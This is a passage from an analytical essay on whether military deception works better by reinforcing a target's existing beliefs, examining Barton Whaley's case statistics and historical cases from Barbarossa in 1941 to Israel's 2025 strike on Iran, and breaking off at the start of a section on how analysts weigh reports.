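Fortitude reinforced an old German belief about Calais and created a new one about an army in Kent, so it can't show whether reinforcing a belief is easier than creating one. Comparing the two requires counting the outcomes of many deceptions. Nearly all the counts behind Magruder's principle come from one researcher, Barton Whaley, who began the work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1960s.

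### Whaley's cases

Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969) lists 68 cases between 1914 and 1968 in which a war, campaign or major battle opened with strategic surprise, strategic deception or both. It also includes 47 smaller, tactical examples and, for contrast, 53 battles with neither surprise nor deception. Whaley defined deception by what the deceiver intended and surprise by what the victim failed to predict, so a case could involve one without the other.

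His main table covers 67 of the strategic cases, omitting the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia because he added it too late. Of these 67, 49 involved both surprise and deception, 11 involved surprise alone and seven involved deception alone. Surprise therefore accompanied 49 of the 56 deceptions, or 88%.

Heuer's summary of Whaley's research gives a slightly higher figure, perhaps because it uses a different definition of success. He reports that deception succeeded in 91% of attempts and that 79% of the cases exploited the target's preconceptions. He adds that none of the attackers had perfect security and that the victims had some warning in every case, but surprise or deception worked anyway.

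Heuer thought these figures confirmed what psychologists had found about expectations. But the 79% measures only how common it was for deception to exploit a preconception. To test the principle, we also need to know how often deception succeeded when it exploited a preconception and when it didn't.

By 1979 Whaley had enlarged his collection to 232 battles in 20 wars, from 1914 to 1973. The CIA paper that named Magruder's principle used this larger collection to compare deceptions that confirmed the target's beliefs with those that tried to change them.

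### 96% against 81%

| | Surprise | No surprise | Total | Share with surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception fitted the target's preconceptions | 106 | 4 | 110 | 96% |
| Deception did not fit them | 17 | 4 | 21 | 81% |

The CIA paper compared the 110 and the 21 with an even split and took the imbalance as support for the principle. But the imbalance only shows what planners chose. They may have shared a mistaken idea of what works, and there is no reason to think both options were open to them equally often.

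The success rates are better evidence, and they favour the principle by 15 percentage points. However, the comparison depends on only eight failures, four in each row. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance would produce a gap at least this large if fitting the target's preconceptions made no difference. If the eight failures fell at random among the 131 cases, the probability that four or more would land among the 21 is

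P = Σ (k = 4 to 8) C(21, k) × C(110, 8 − k) / C(131, 8) ≈ 0.023

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this probability is below 0.05, so the gap qualifies, but one changed judgement can undo it. If a second historian decided that one of the four failures in the bottom row had achieved surprise after all, the probability would rise to 0.08. If he decided instead that this deception had fitted a preconception, it would rise to 0.10. Other changes matter less: turning one of the 106 successes into a failure gives 0.036.

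The success rate in the bottom row is also very uncertain because it comes from only 21 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 95%, compared with 91% to 99% for the top row.

Even at face value, 81% is a high success rate for changing beliefs, which is supposed to be hard. The bottom row may also include deceptions that weren't meant to change a belief, because the target had no firm view or the deceiver only wanted to confuse him.

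Fisher's test also assumes that the cases are independent, which is doubtful. Whaley's 1969 list counts the German attacks on the Netherlands, Belgium and France on 10 May 1940 as three cases, and the attacks on Denmark and Norway on 9 April as two. Of the 67 strategic cases in his table, 40 come from the Second World War, in which the same few staffs often faced each other. If the larger collection has the same problem, the p-value of 0.023 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Whaley used no statistical tests because he had not drawn his cases at random.

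### Missing failures

Only six of Whaley's cases were already labelled as deceptions when he found them. About halfway through the research, he began looking closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise. This is a good way to uncover hidden deceptions, but it finds successful ones more easily than failed ones, so it tends to overstate the success rate. Suppose that 50 of 100 deceptions succeed, and that a researcher finds 45 of the successes but only five of the failures. The success rate among the cases he finds will be 90%.

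Whaley believed his strategic list was almost complete, because the standard histories gave some sign of whether each large operation had involved surprise or deception. But he finished shortly before the British and American governments began to open their files on wartime deception, so those histories had gaps.

The 1969 list does not include Operation Cockade. In 1943 the Allies tried to hold German troops in the west by pretending to prepare landings near Boulogne, in Brittany and in Norway. The Germans barely reacted to the threat to France and kept moving divisions out of the country. No real landing followed, so Cockade did not meet Whaley's requirement that a case open a war, campaign or major battle.

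He did not apply this requirement strictly, though. His list includes Hitler's pretence, kept up until 1942, that he still planned to invade Britain. No battle followed that either, but the British believed it.

If failures of every kind are missing, the success rates in both rows are too high, but the gap between them might be unchanged. Including Cockade would narrow the gap. The part of the operation aimed at Boulogne fitted German commanders' preconceptions, because they most expected an invasion on that stretch of coast, but it still failed. If the larger collection also leaves Cockade out, adding it to the top row raises the probability from 0.023 to 0.036. A second missing failure of the same kind would raise it to 0.052.

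Abraham Ben-Zvi studied five surprise attacks and found that in each one the victim had discounted specific warnings. Heuer objected that Ben-Zvi had left out the cases in which analysts were right to discount a warning. Yet Heuer accepted Whaley's figures, to which a similar objection applies.

### Judging beliefs after the event

Whoever filled in the table had to decide what each target believed before the deception began, while already knowing how the battle had gone. Whaley had defined deception and surprise separately, but preconception and surprise are harder to separate, because a commander who is surprised must have expected something else. That expectation is easy to record as a preconception, even though it is hard to tell whether the commander already held it or got it from the deceiver. If it came from the deceiver, the case is a successful attempt to change a belief and belongs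 in the bottom row.

Whaley gives Normandy as an example of surprise caused by preconception, but a single yes-or-no entry can't record both the Germans' existing belief about Calais and their new one about the army in Kent.

Researchers can also disagree about whether a deception took place. In her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, Roberta Wohlstetter blamed the American failure on the difficulty of picking out real warnings from a mass of irrelevant reports. Whaley at first agreed with her, but later decided that the Japanese had planned and carried out a skilful deception. Surprise is also a matter of judgement. Whaley wrote in 2007 that he had never been comfortable with his measure of it, and that surprise is probably never total or entirely absent. The table contains only eight failures, so a few borderline decisions could determine the result.

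The two rows may also describe different military situations. A general who reinforces the enemy's expectation then attacks where the enemy is not looking. He might achieve surprise even without deception, as attackers did in 11 of Whaley's strategic cases. He would not have that advantage if he had to attack at the obvious place. So the location of the attack may partly explain the higher success rate in the top row. The comparison could also understate the advantage of reinforcing beliefs, if planners try to overturn a belief only when they have unusually good means of doing so, such as a network of trusted double agents.

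Surprise is an imperfect measure of success. Daniel and colleagues argue that deceptions are often credited as successes when they change only what the target believes, but that the proper test is whether the deceiver benefits from what the target does. A surprised defender may still have enough troops in the right place, and that deception would still appear in the table as a success.

### False alarms

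Whaley also counted false alarms, which can change what a target believes. At least one false alarm preceded 17 of the 102 operations that achieved surprise (17%), but only three of the 61 that did not (5%). He thought repeated alarms had made the victims distrust the source and pay less attention to later warnings.

In at least five of the 17 cases, some of the earlier warnings were accurate when given, but the attacker then postponed the operation. About 44% of the 162 operations with a planned date started late. Postponements discredited sources such as Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, just before they gave the correct warning.

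This suggests that targets become less willing to believe a warning when their own experience seems to count against it. A deceiver could exploit this by provoking false alarms. The evidence is limited because Whaley selected many of the battles without surprise to provide a contrast.

### Ten leaked plans

Whaley found ten cases in which one side obtained the other's detailed plans before an attack. According to Heuer, five of the plans were fabricated and five were genuine. The recipients believed all five fabricated plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones.

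If recipients had been equally likely to believe either kind, chance would produce a split this uneven, in one direction or the other, about 5% of the time. All five fabrications were believed, but at the usual 95% confidence level that is consistent with a long-run rate of belief as low as 48%. The result could also depend on a single doubtful case. Heuer does not name the ten cases, but the haversack at Gaza is an obvious candidate for one of the fabrications, and historians now question how much it influenced the Ottoman command. If the Turks disbelieved it, the count for fabrications falls to four out of five, and the probability of a split at least that uneven arising by chance rises to 21%.

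The sample also has selection problems. An attacker who learns that the enemy has believed a genuine leak can cancel or redesign the operation, and historians may then have no attack to study. A recipient who quietly recognises a forgery may leave little trace of having done so.

The ten cases do show that armies have rejected genuine plans more than once. Magruder's principle is a plausible explanation, since a forger can write a plan to match what the enemy expects, while a genuine plan for a surprise attack will often contradict those expectations. To test this, a historian would have to establish what each recipient expected before the papers arrived. A general fear of trickery could also have led recipients to reject genuine plans, although it would not explain why they believed all the forgeries.

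Heuer suspected that people often see deception where there is none, and that historians rarely study such cases. In his example, Israeli military intelligence judged in November 1977 that Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was probably a cover for preparations to attack.

### Later studies

In his introduction to the 2007 reprint of his book, Whaley named three substantial analyses that it had inspired, and said that no one had truly tried to replicate it. William Harris wrote a detailed critique for the RAND Corporation in 1973. In 1982 Ronald Sherwin analysed 93 strategic deceptions in a chapter that also carries Whaley's name, and in 1985 John Van Vleet studied the tactical cases. Because Sherwin took his cases from Whaley's enlarged database and Van Vleet relied mainly on it, their studies can reveal new patterns in Whaley's data but can't show whether he chose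 and classified the cases well.

Some researchers doubted that counting cases was the right method. In the 1980 report by Daniel and colleagues, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin argued that each strategic deception is so complex and distinctive that past frequencies don't help predict the next one. This goes too far, because the same argument would rule out learning from any set of complicated events, but it is a fair objection to a table that reduces Normandy to a single entry.

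*Military Deception in Focus*, a newer study in the *Journal of Information Warfare*, uses a random sample of 40 historical battles, which avoids one of the problems with Whaley's data. It estimates that 30% to 53% of operations used deception, compared with earlier estimates of more than 80%. The share among Whaley's strategic cases is 84% (57 of 68), but he selected those cases for surprise or deception.

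The random sample of forty battles shows how often commanders use deception, but it is far too small to show whether deception works better when it fits the target's beliefs. Suppose the true success rates were 96% for deceptions that confirm beliefs and 81% for those that try to change them, and planners chose between the two approaches as often as they did in the CIA table. A researcher would then need about 330 deceptions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rates of deception found in the random sample, finding that many would require studying between 600 and 1,100 battles.

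## What do other cases show, from 1941 to 2025?

Records of individual cases sometimes show how a target came to hold a belief, or what he knew that should have changed it, which Whaley's counts can't. The six cases below all ended with the target surprised or badly wrong, so they don't show how often such deceptions fail. But in each case we can ask how much of the mistake the target had already made before the deception began.

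### Stalin and the German attack of 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 with about three million troops. Joseph Stalin expected to fight Hitler eventually, but not that summer. Germany was still at war with Britain, and Stalin doubted that Hitler would choose to fight on two fronts, as Germany had in the First World War. Germany was also receiving Soviet oil and grain under a trade agreement. On 20 March Filipp Golikov, head of Soviet military intelligence, sent Stalin a survey of German preparations. He concluded that Germany would most likely attack after it beat Britain or made peace with it, and that talk of war that spring was disinformation from British or perhaps German intelligence.

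The Germans couldn't hide an army of that size, so they supplied reasons for it to be there. On 15 February the high command, OKW, ordered its staffs to pass off the later stages of the build-up as a huge bluff, meant to distract the British from a coming invasion of Britain. The Germans also spread stories that the troops were there to defend against a Soviet attack or to put pressure on Moscow. One channel was Orests Berlings, a Latvian journalist in Berlin. The Soviets took him for their own agent, but he worked for the Germans, and he reported that Hitler wanted to make Stalin more accommodating.

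The pressure story suited Stalin, who expected Hitler to make demands before attacking. An ultimatum would have given him time to bargain or mobilise. In *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973), Whaley argued that the Germans planted the idea of an ultimatum, and that it made Stalin confident in a wrong conclusion when he might otherwise have been unsure. It is hard to prove that they planted it, because diplomats and journalists were spreading the same rumour and Hitler's past behaviour already suggested it. He had made demands on Austria, Czechoslovakia and Poland before moving against them. But Stalin also had a more recent counterexample, since Germany had attacked Yugoslavia on 6 April without an ultimatum.

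Stalin had other contrary evidence, and Whaley counted more than eighty warnings. In April a German reconnaissance aircraft came down near Rovno, inside Soviet territory, carrying film and a map of the border region. By 21 June the Soviet government was complaining of 180 overflights in two months. On 17 June the state security chief, Vsevolod Merkulov, forwarded a report from a source in German air force headquarters that preparations for an attack were complete. Stalin wrote an obscenity on it and called the source a disinformer.

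Stalin had reasonably concluded on his own that Hitler would finish with Britain first, and the Germans explained their troops' purpose in a way that fitted this belief. He also distrusted British warnings without German help, since Winston Churchill had an obvious interest in drawing him into the war. Disbelief doesn't explain everything Stalin did, because even when he took the danger seriously, he was afraid of starting the war himself. The order that finally went out to Soviet border commands, just after midnight on 22 June, warned of a possible attack within two days but told them not to respond to provocations. He might therefore have held his forces back in any case.

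### Sicily, 1943

By the summer of 1943 the Allies held North Africa, and Sicily was the obvious next step. In early June they captured Pantelleria and three smaller Italian islands nearby. Yet when the first 180,000 Allied troops attacked Sicily on 10 July, the Italian garrison had only two German divisions to support it. According to Gregory Hospodor's chapter in Rein's *Weaving the Tangled Web* (2018), a US Army collection on deception, the German high command sent one division to Sardinia and one to Corsica between March and July. Over the same period, the number of German divisions in the Balkans rose from eight to eighteen. Seven of the added divisions went to Greece.

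Hitler had long worried about an Allied landing in the Balkans, and the British knew this from decrypted German messages. Dudley Clarke's deception staff in Cairo had already run two smaller operations that played on the fear. The British may therefore have helped build the preconception they were now exploiting.

The new plan, Operation Barclay, threatened Greece and Crete with an invented British Twelfth Army. Bacon (1998), in *Second World War Deception*, says it had twelve fictitious divisions. In the cover story, this army would land in late May and another force would attack southern France soon afterwards. The British planned to let the Germans learn of two postponements, each of about a month, so that German forces would still be waiting in the wrong places in July. Clarke's staff advertised for Greek interpreters and laid out more than a hundred dummy landing craft in eastern Libya,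 the only sector that German aircraft could still photograph.

The best-known part of the plan was Operation Mincemeat. On 30 April a British submarine released a corpse dressed as a Royal Marines major off Huelva, Spain. The corpse carried a letter from one senior British general to another. The letter named Greece as a target, hinted at Sardinia as a second, and said the Allies would pretend to threaten Sicily as cover. Anyone who believed it would therefore take real preparations against Sicily as a sign that the Allies were going somewhere else. The Spanish authorities passed copies to the Germans. According to Bacon, the German army's intelligence branch for the west called the find "absolutely convincing". Hospodor argues that the Germans believed the letter because it contained only what they already suspected.

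The Italians were harder to persuade. They expected the Allies to land on Sicily, and Hospodor writes that they never fully accepted the story. He quotes the historian Thaddeus Holt, who found that by 10 July there was "general recognition", especially in Italian intelligence, that Sicily would be attacked. This is hard to reconcile with Bacon's claim that the Allies achieved total surprise against both countries, unless he meant that only the date and the exact beaches were a surprise.

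Sicily allows a comparison that Whaley's table does not, because a single false plan was aimed at people with different preconceptions. The plan worked better on Hitler, whose fear it matched, than on the Italians, whose expectation it contradicted. Magruder's principle predicts this, but there are other explanations. Holt rated the Italian intelligence services by far the most competent on the Axis side, and he says the Allies did not make Italy a prime target of their large deceptions. The Italians also had more reason than Hitler to think first about their own territory.

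It is also unclear how many of the divisions in the Balkans were there because of Barclay, since German troops fought two large campaigns against Yugoslav partisans in the first half of 1943. Hospodor adds that the Germans had a sound reason to keep their garrison on Sicily small. An Italian surrender, which did come in September, would have stranded it. He considers it impossible to say how much each concern contributed.

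The invented divisions had a clearer effect. The Germans came to believe that the Allies had about twenty more divisions in the Mediterranean than they did. Bacon puts the overestimate for the eastern part at 100%. Clarke's staff had been building up these units since March 1942 with false badges, radio traffic and paperwork. Eberhard Rodt, a German general who fought on Sicily, still believed in 1951 that about fifty Allied divisions had been waiting in North Africa. The British had to create this belief, as with the imaginary army in Kent.

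### Israel in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had relied on two assumptions that Israelis came to call "the Concept". The first was that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel and, in particular, disable Israeli air bases. The second was that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. According to Tal Tovy's chapter on the war in Rein's collection, the Israelis did not expect Egypt to have the necessary weapons in service before 1975 or 1976.

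The Concept began as a fair reading of Egypt's position. Israel had destroyed the Egyptian air force in 1967, and Egypt could not retake the whole Sinai Peninsula without an air force that could challenge Israel's. But in October 1972 President Anwar Sadat settled on a smaller war. His army would cross the Suez Canal, seize a strip eight to twelve kilometres wide and stay protected by anti-aircraft missiles on the Egyptian side. This plan did not require the aircraft the Israelis were waiting for. BESA Center's *The Yom Kippur War* blames Israel's generals and politicians as much as its intelligence officers for missing this change in Sadat's thinking.

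Sadat then ordered a study of how Israel thought about its security. Israel had no published doctrine, so the Egyptians worked from its leaders' press interviews, which were plentiful because an election was due in October. They learned that the Israelis thought Egypt had crippled its own army by expelling its Soviet advisers in the summer of 1972. The army had been in a bad state for some months after the expulsion. As it recovered, Egyptian officials went on telling journalists about poor maintenance and useless air defences, and Israeli newspapers repeated the stories. Egyptian officials also leaked rumours of a quarrel with Syria and publicly promoted an oil embargo as an alternative to war.

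Egypt disguised its military preparations for the 1973 war as an exercise. It had held large exercises every spring and autumn since 1968, and the Israelis knew the outline of the one scheduled for 1–7 October. The Egyptians called up about 140,000 reservists on 27 September and released many of them on 4 October. They drove bridging equipment up to the canal in convoys, hid some of it there and drove the convoys back. Soldiers fished and swam in the canal on the morning of the attack. Even most Egyptian officers thought it was an exercise, and divisional commanders learned the date of the war only on 3 October.

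None of this hid the build-up. Israeli intelligence had received reports of Egyptian war plans in December 1972 and again in April and May 1973, when Israel began to mobilise. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, insisted that war was unlikely, and when none came his reputation grew. Whaley found the same effect with false alarms. Sadat may have produced it on purpose, or he may have meant to attack in May. On 30 September the Israeli general staff heard that the Syrian army was in position for war. Zeira's officers read the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise. They changed their minds early on 6 October, which by Tovy's count gave the army about ten hours' warning instead of the 24 to 48 it had planned on.

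A comparison with Syria helps to judge how much the Egyptian plan contributed. As far as anyone can tell with its archives closed, Syria deceived much less than Egypt did. Its army already stood close to the Israeli lines and could switch from defence to attack with little visible preparation. The Israelis still misread Syria's intentions because they had decided that Syria would follow Egypt, so Sadat's planners hid Syria's intentions by hiding Egypt's.

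The other comparison is with the United States. Cohen and Davis (2012), in *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory*, report that Washington assumed until the attack began that Israeli deterrence would hold, despite a good deal of intelligence to the contrary. Segal, Ahn and Jalota (2012), in *The Yom Kippur War*, add that once leaders in both countries had ruled out a total war, they failed to consider a limited one. Heuer describes an official post-mortem in which American analysts admitted that they had compared each day's reports with the previous day's but had not gone back over the whole body of evidence. The Americans were not the main audience for the Egyptian exercise, but they may have taken their view partly from the Israelis, in which case their error was not fully independent of Israel's.

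The Concept, which predates the deception, therefore explains why the Israelis thought war unlikely. The exercise explains why they still thought so in the last week, with five Egyptian divisions on the canal. The deception probably had most of its effect that week, by giving Zeira's officers an ordinary reason for movements that they could see. Accounts differ on how much the lost warning mattered on the battlefield. *Strategic surprise or fundamental flaws?*, a study of Israel's early defeats, notes that historians at first blamed the lack of warning, while many experts later blamed poor preparation for war.

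### Curveball

"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that he had helped build mobile laboratories where Iraq made biological weapons. The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated about a hundred reports based on it between early 2000 and late 2001. The story was false. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb examined the case in its March 2005 report on US intelligence about weapons of mass destruction.

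American analysts had good reasons to suspect Iraq. It had concealed a biological weapons programme from United Nations inspectors until 1995, and the inspectors had wondered about mobile laboratories. Analysts who remembered this had come to treat the lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment, and laboratories on trucks would explain why nobody had found a factory.

The intelligence agencies had already judged that Iraq could be making biological weapons when Curveball supplied details that seemed to confirm it. In October 2002 their joint estimate stated that Iraq had such weapons, and the commission found that this judgement rested almost entirely on his reports. In February 2003, six weeks before the invasion, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council about the mobile laboratories Curveball had described.

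There was evidence against both Curveball and his story. The Germans would not let American officers question him, and the one American who met him before the war doubted his reliability. In the autumn of 2002 a German official told a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be a fabricator. Satellite photographs of one site showed a wall across the route he said the trucks used, but analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. Fear of deception, which had discredited genuine German plans in Belgium in 1940, here helped a false report stay credible.

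Curveball lied, but not as part of a military deception. The commission found no evidence that anyone had directed him, including the Iraqi exile groups that wanted an invasion. When he began talking, he was seeking asylum, and he could hardly have planned for an American estimate two years later. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had lied to bring down Saddam Hussein. That may be true, or he may have adopted this more flattering motive later.

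His lies explain the claim about mobile laboratories and much of the confidence about biological weapons. They don't explain the failure to check him, or the wider belief that Iraq was rearming, which also rested on mistaken judgements about chemical and nuclear weapons that had nothing to do with him. The commission found that the Defense Intelligence Agency had not tried to establish whether he was reliable. When CIA investigators went to Iraq after the war, his family told them he had been abroad at the time of an accident he claimed to have witnessed, and travel records confirmed it.

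### Hamas before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, broke through the Israeli border fence, killed more than 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. In February 2025 the Israeli army published findings from its own inquiries. According to The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*, the investigators found that the army had believed that Hamas did not want a large war, that rockets were the main danger from Gaza, and that intelligence would warn it of anything bigger. They called these beliefs "rooted and deep" and found no serious attempt to question them.

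Some of the beliefs came from a short war in May 2021. The Israelis thought it had deterred Hamas and wrecked much of its tunnel network. Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, drew the opposite conclusion. *Yahya Sinwar’s Plan for the Invasion of Israel* (Shiri and Iserovich) quotes a letter from that month in which he boasted that his forces had shattered Israel's image. *The Strategic Origins of Hamas’s October 7 Attack* (Sobelman, 2026) argues from captured papers that Hamas gradually came to believe it had a realistic chance of bringing about Israel's collapse.

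More of these papers appeared in 2026. The Israeli army captured them, and outsiders see only the selection released by the Amit Institute, which former Israeli intelligence officers run. On 24 August 2022 Sinwar wrote that activity in the weeks before the attack should be intense but look routine. The Jerusalem Post describes a second paper, "Building a Strategic Deception Plan", dated 13 September 2022. In it, Hamas planners proposed more frequent drills near the border, continued talks about exchanging prisoners, and repeated call-ups of the Nukhba, their elite force, until Israel could no longer tell which call-up was real.

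Hamas also held its fire during several rounds of fighting between Israel and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, although this made it look weak in Gaza. It said through mediators that it wanted calm and economic relief. In September 2023 it revived protests at the border and then let them die down. Herzi Halevi, then the commander of the Israeli army, later said "they tricked us completely", as reported in Ynet's *'Got to give it to Hamas'*.

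The Israelis had strong evidence against their view. In 2018 they received an outline of the invasion plan, which they called "Jericho Wall". Zitun reports in *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* that intelligence officers dismissed it as unrealistic. Hamas also made a television series with scenes much like the later attack. In November 2025 an expert committee under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries. Israel National News reports that the committee concluded the army had not lacked information, and that a professional analysis of it could have prompted an alert.

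The night before Hamas's attack is the clearest example. According to Ynet's *October 7*, which draws on findings that the Israeli censors released in autumn 2026, at least five warning signs reached military intelligence and the southern command. They included movements in Hamas's rocket and anti-tank units, and the arrival of its military chief, Mohammed Deif, in an underground shelter. Officers considered each sign separately and found a harmless explanation for it.

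One of those explanations may have come from Hamas. Forty-five Israeli SIM cards became active in Gaza between the evening of 5 October and the early morning of the attack. Michigan Public (2025) reports that agents of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, discounted the activations because a similar number had occurred at the same time the year before. That was about three weeks after the Hamas planners had proposed repeated false call-ups. The planners may have created the precedent deliberately, much as the British taught the Germans to expect Mosquitoes over Berlin, but the link between the proposal and the SIM cards is a guess based on the dates.

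It is hard to judge how far the deception was responsible, partly because both sides have reasons to exaggerate it. Hamas leaders have boasted of their cunning, and Israeli generals look better if they were tricked than if they ignored a captured plan. The army worded its claim cautiously in an English summary quoted in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), stating that "in hindsight" Hamas had used deception that "reinforced this perception". The perception was older than the deception. Israeli officers rejected Jericho Wall four years before the date on either planning paper, although Zitun writes that Sinwar had been counting on total surprise since about 2017.

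Several other causes did not depend on Hamas. The Israelis regarded Iran and Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement it supports, as the greater threats. They trusted the fence so much that they stationed fewer troops behind it. The COVID-19 pandemic delayed the invasion plan by two years, and the quiet reassured the Israelis further. Zitun adds that intelligence officers valued harmony over argument. Hamas also kept its secret well. Sinwar wanted none of the fighters to know the overall aim.

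Documents released since the attack are better evidence of what Israeli leaders believed than of why they believed it. In February 2026 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu released intelligence papers from the eight months before the attack. *Netanyahu offentliggjør etterretningsdokumenter fra før 7. oktober* (Internasjonale Kristne Ambassade Jerusalem, 2026) reports that both military intelligence and the Shin Bet thought Hamas wanted economic improvements and lasting quiet. *‘Shocking Lack of Understanding' of Hamas’s Intentions, Internal Report Reveals* (Isaac, 2026) describes a Shin Bet paper from two days before the attack, in which the agency's chief, Ronen Bar, discussed how to secure a long truce. Both releases serve Netanyahu, who blames the security services and has refused an independent inquiry, and Bar had sued him for defamation the day before the second release. Still, the papers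 agree with what the army had already admitted about itself.

### Israel's strike on Iran in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran early on 13 June 2025, bombing nuclear sites and killing senior commanders and scientists. American and Iranian negotiators had arranged to meet in Oman two days later for a sixth round of talks on Iran's nuclear programme. *The New York Times* reported that Iranian leaders had been preparing for an Israeli attack if the talks failed, but never expected one before the meeting. Some thought warnings of an imminent attack were propaganda to make them concede more. Several commanders spent the night at home instead of in safe houses.

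The Iranians made a narrower mistake than the Israelis had in 2023. They knew who might attack them and why, but were wrong about the date. They also had evidence against their view of the date. On 11 June the United States began withdrawing staff from its embassy in Baghdad. President Donald Trump's sixty-day deadline for Iran to reach an agreement had passed. On 12 June he said he did not want Israel to attack while a deal was possible, but also that an attack "could very well happen".

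The meeting in Oman was really scheduled, and the Omani foreign minister had announced it publicly. Whether anyone used it as planted evidence is less certain. On the day of the strike, Israeli officials told Axios that Trump had only pretended to oppose an attack. They said Netanyahu's aides had briefed reporters about a made-up disagreement between the two leaders so that the people on Israel's target list would stay where they were. The United States did not confirm this. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the attack unilateral and said the United States was not involved, but in November Trump said he had been very much in charge of it.

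These statements can't all be accurate, and each speaker had a motive for what he said. Israeli officials wanted to look clever and to show that Washington was behind them. Rubio wanted to keep Iran from retaliating against American troops. If the Israelis did give reporters a false account of the disagreement, as they claim, that was deception. Their claim about Trump needs better evidence, such as American records showing that he kept the talks on the calendar to mislead Iran. The Iranians might have relaxed even if both sides had meant to negotiate, because people seldom expect an attack two days before a negotiation.

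American officials did confirm a deception nine days later, when the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that some bombers had flown west over the Pacific as decoys while the strike force flew east. That deception was American and covered a different attack, so it does not corroborate the Israeli account of 13 June.

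### How much work did the deceivers do?

Syria did the least to deceive its target in 1973, since its army was already in place and Israel's view of Egypt also led it to discount a Syrian attack. Curveball did the next least. He invented a good deal, but he had no plan and no staff, and it was mostly American agencies that turned his story into an official judgement. If the officials' account is true, the Israeli effort in June 2025 was also small, consisting of a few false briefings around a meeting already scheduled.

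Hamas worked for longer and gave up more. It lost standing in Gaza by holding back while Israel fought Islamic Jihad, in order to reinforce a belief that the Israelis mostly held already. Egypt and Germany had a harder job because they had to move large armies up to a border in plain view. Stalin and Zeira needed little encouragement to think that war was unlikely, so the deceivers put most of their effort into providing another explanation for the troops. The British did the most work, before the invasion of Sicily. The island was such an obvious target that they built up an imaginary army over more than a year, and they still failed to convince the Italians.

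In this ranking, how much the deceiver has to do depends less on how firmly the target holds his belief than on how much visible evidence contradicts it. Stalin was at least as confident as the Israelis were in 2023, but the Germans had to explain the presence of three million men, while Hamas could hide a few thousand among its ordinary drills. A preconception spares the deceiver most of the work of persuasion, but he still has to account for whatever the target can see. The Egyptians and Germans did so with explanations that were new to the target, such as a particular exercise or a bluff against Britain.

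## Why do trained analysts accept false evidence that fits their expectations?

Intelligence analysts know that opponents lie to them, and they learn to compare sources. Heuer still thought that preconceptions affected conclusions more in intelligence analysis than in most other fields, because the evidence is so often vague and contradictory. He blamed cognitive biases, which are errors that consistently lean in one direction because of how the mind processes information. These biases affect even analysts who have no preferred answer.

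The experiments he relied on date mostly from the 1960s and 1970s. Psychologists have since repeated some of them, with mixed results.

### Ambiguous evidence and first impressions

The vaguer a report is, the more its meaning depends on what the reader expects. Trucks near a border could be there for an exercise or an invasion, and an analyst who expects an exercise will tend to see one. Heuer added that people need more and clearer information to recognise something unexpected than something expected. A deceiver can therefore leave real preparations in view, as the Egyptians did in 1973, if the target has a familiar explanation for them.

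Impressions also form quickly and then resist change. Heuer thought this put analysts at a disadvantage, because they are usually the first to study a new problem, when the evidence is poorest. A minister who first looks at the problem months later, with better evidence, might judge it more accurately. A deceiver can exploit this by presenting a false story early.

Heuer relied here on a 1964 experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter. They projected eight colour slides, each starting at one of three degrees of blur, and gradually sharpened them over 13, 35 or 122 seconds, always stopping before full focus. The more blurred a slide was at the start, the less likely viewers were to recognise it at the end. *Object identification in preschool children and adults* (Bernstein, Loftus and Meltzoff, 2005) describes another experiment, in which viewers who watched pictures sharpen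 did far worse than viewers who watched them blur. Bruner and Potter concluded that people guess early and keep the guess until something plainly contradicts it.

The effect does not always appear. In *Perception as hypothesis testing*, Salthouse and Danziger (1978) used line drawings partly covered by strips of paper. In their first experiment, students identified 64% of the drawings when they saw only the test version and 68% when they had already seen six versions with less showing, so the earlier views did no harm. The researchers also showed how such an effect could be a statistical illusion. Someone who has seen earlier versions will already have recognised the easy drawings. If a researcher counts only the drawings still unrecognised, that person is tested on the hard ones and seems to do worse.

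Bernstein and colleagues found the effect in 48 young children and 16 adults. It appeared whether they blurred, shrank or cropped the pictures or added visual noise. However, they kept the total viewing time equal, so people who started with a clearer picture saw each version for 1.2 seconds instead of 0.6, which may have helped them.

Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Object Recognition's Garden Path*, found that the result depends on how the researcher degrades the picture. Blurring caused a clear delay in recognition, redrawing the picture in coarse black squares caused a smaller one, and breaking it into fragments caused no significant delay. The effect of blurring persisted across intervals of up to 105 seconds, during which participants looked at other objects.

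Rohrlich and colleagues also tested Bruner and Potter's explanation that holding on to a wrong guess causes the delay. If it does, people who have guessed wrongly should do worse afterwards than people who have not guessed. In an experiment, 40 students answered correctly 44% of the time after a wrong guess and 43% of the time after no guess. The researchers think that viewers of a blurred picture group the shapes wrongly, and that this grouping carries over to the next view. In an earlier study, for example, people merged a black puppy with its shadow and guessed that it was a bull, a hog or a grand piano.

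If that is the cause, the experiment is a poor model for intelligence work, because an analyst reading reports of troop movements has no shapes to group. Heuer may still be right that analysts who come to a problem late judge it more accurately, but the experiment with blurred pictures is weak evidence for it.

### Reports that arrive one at a time

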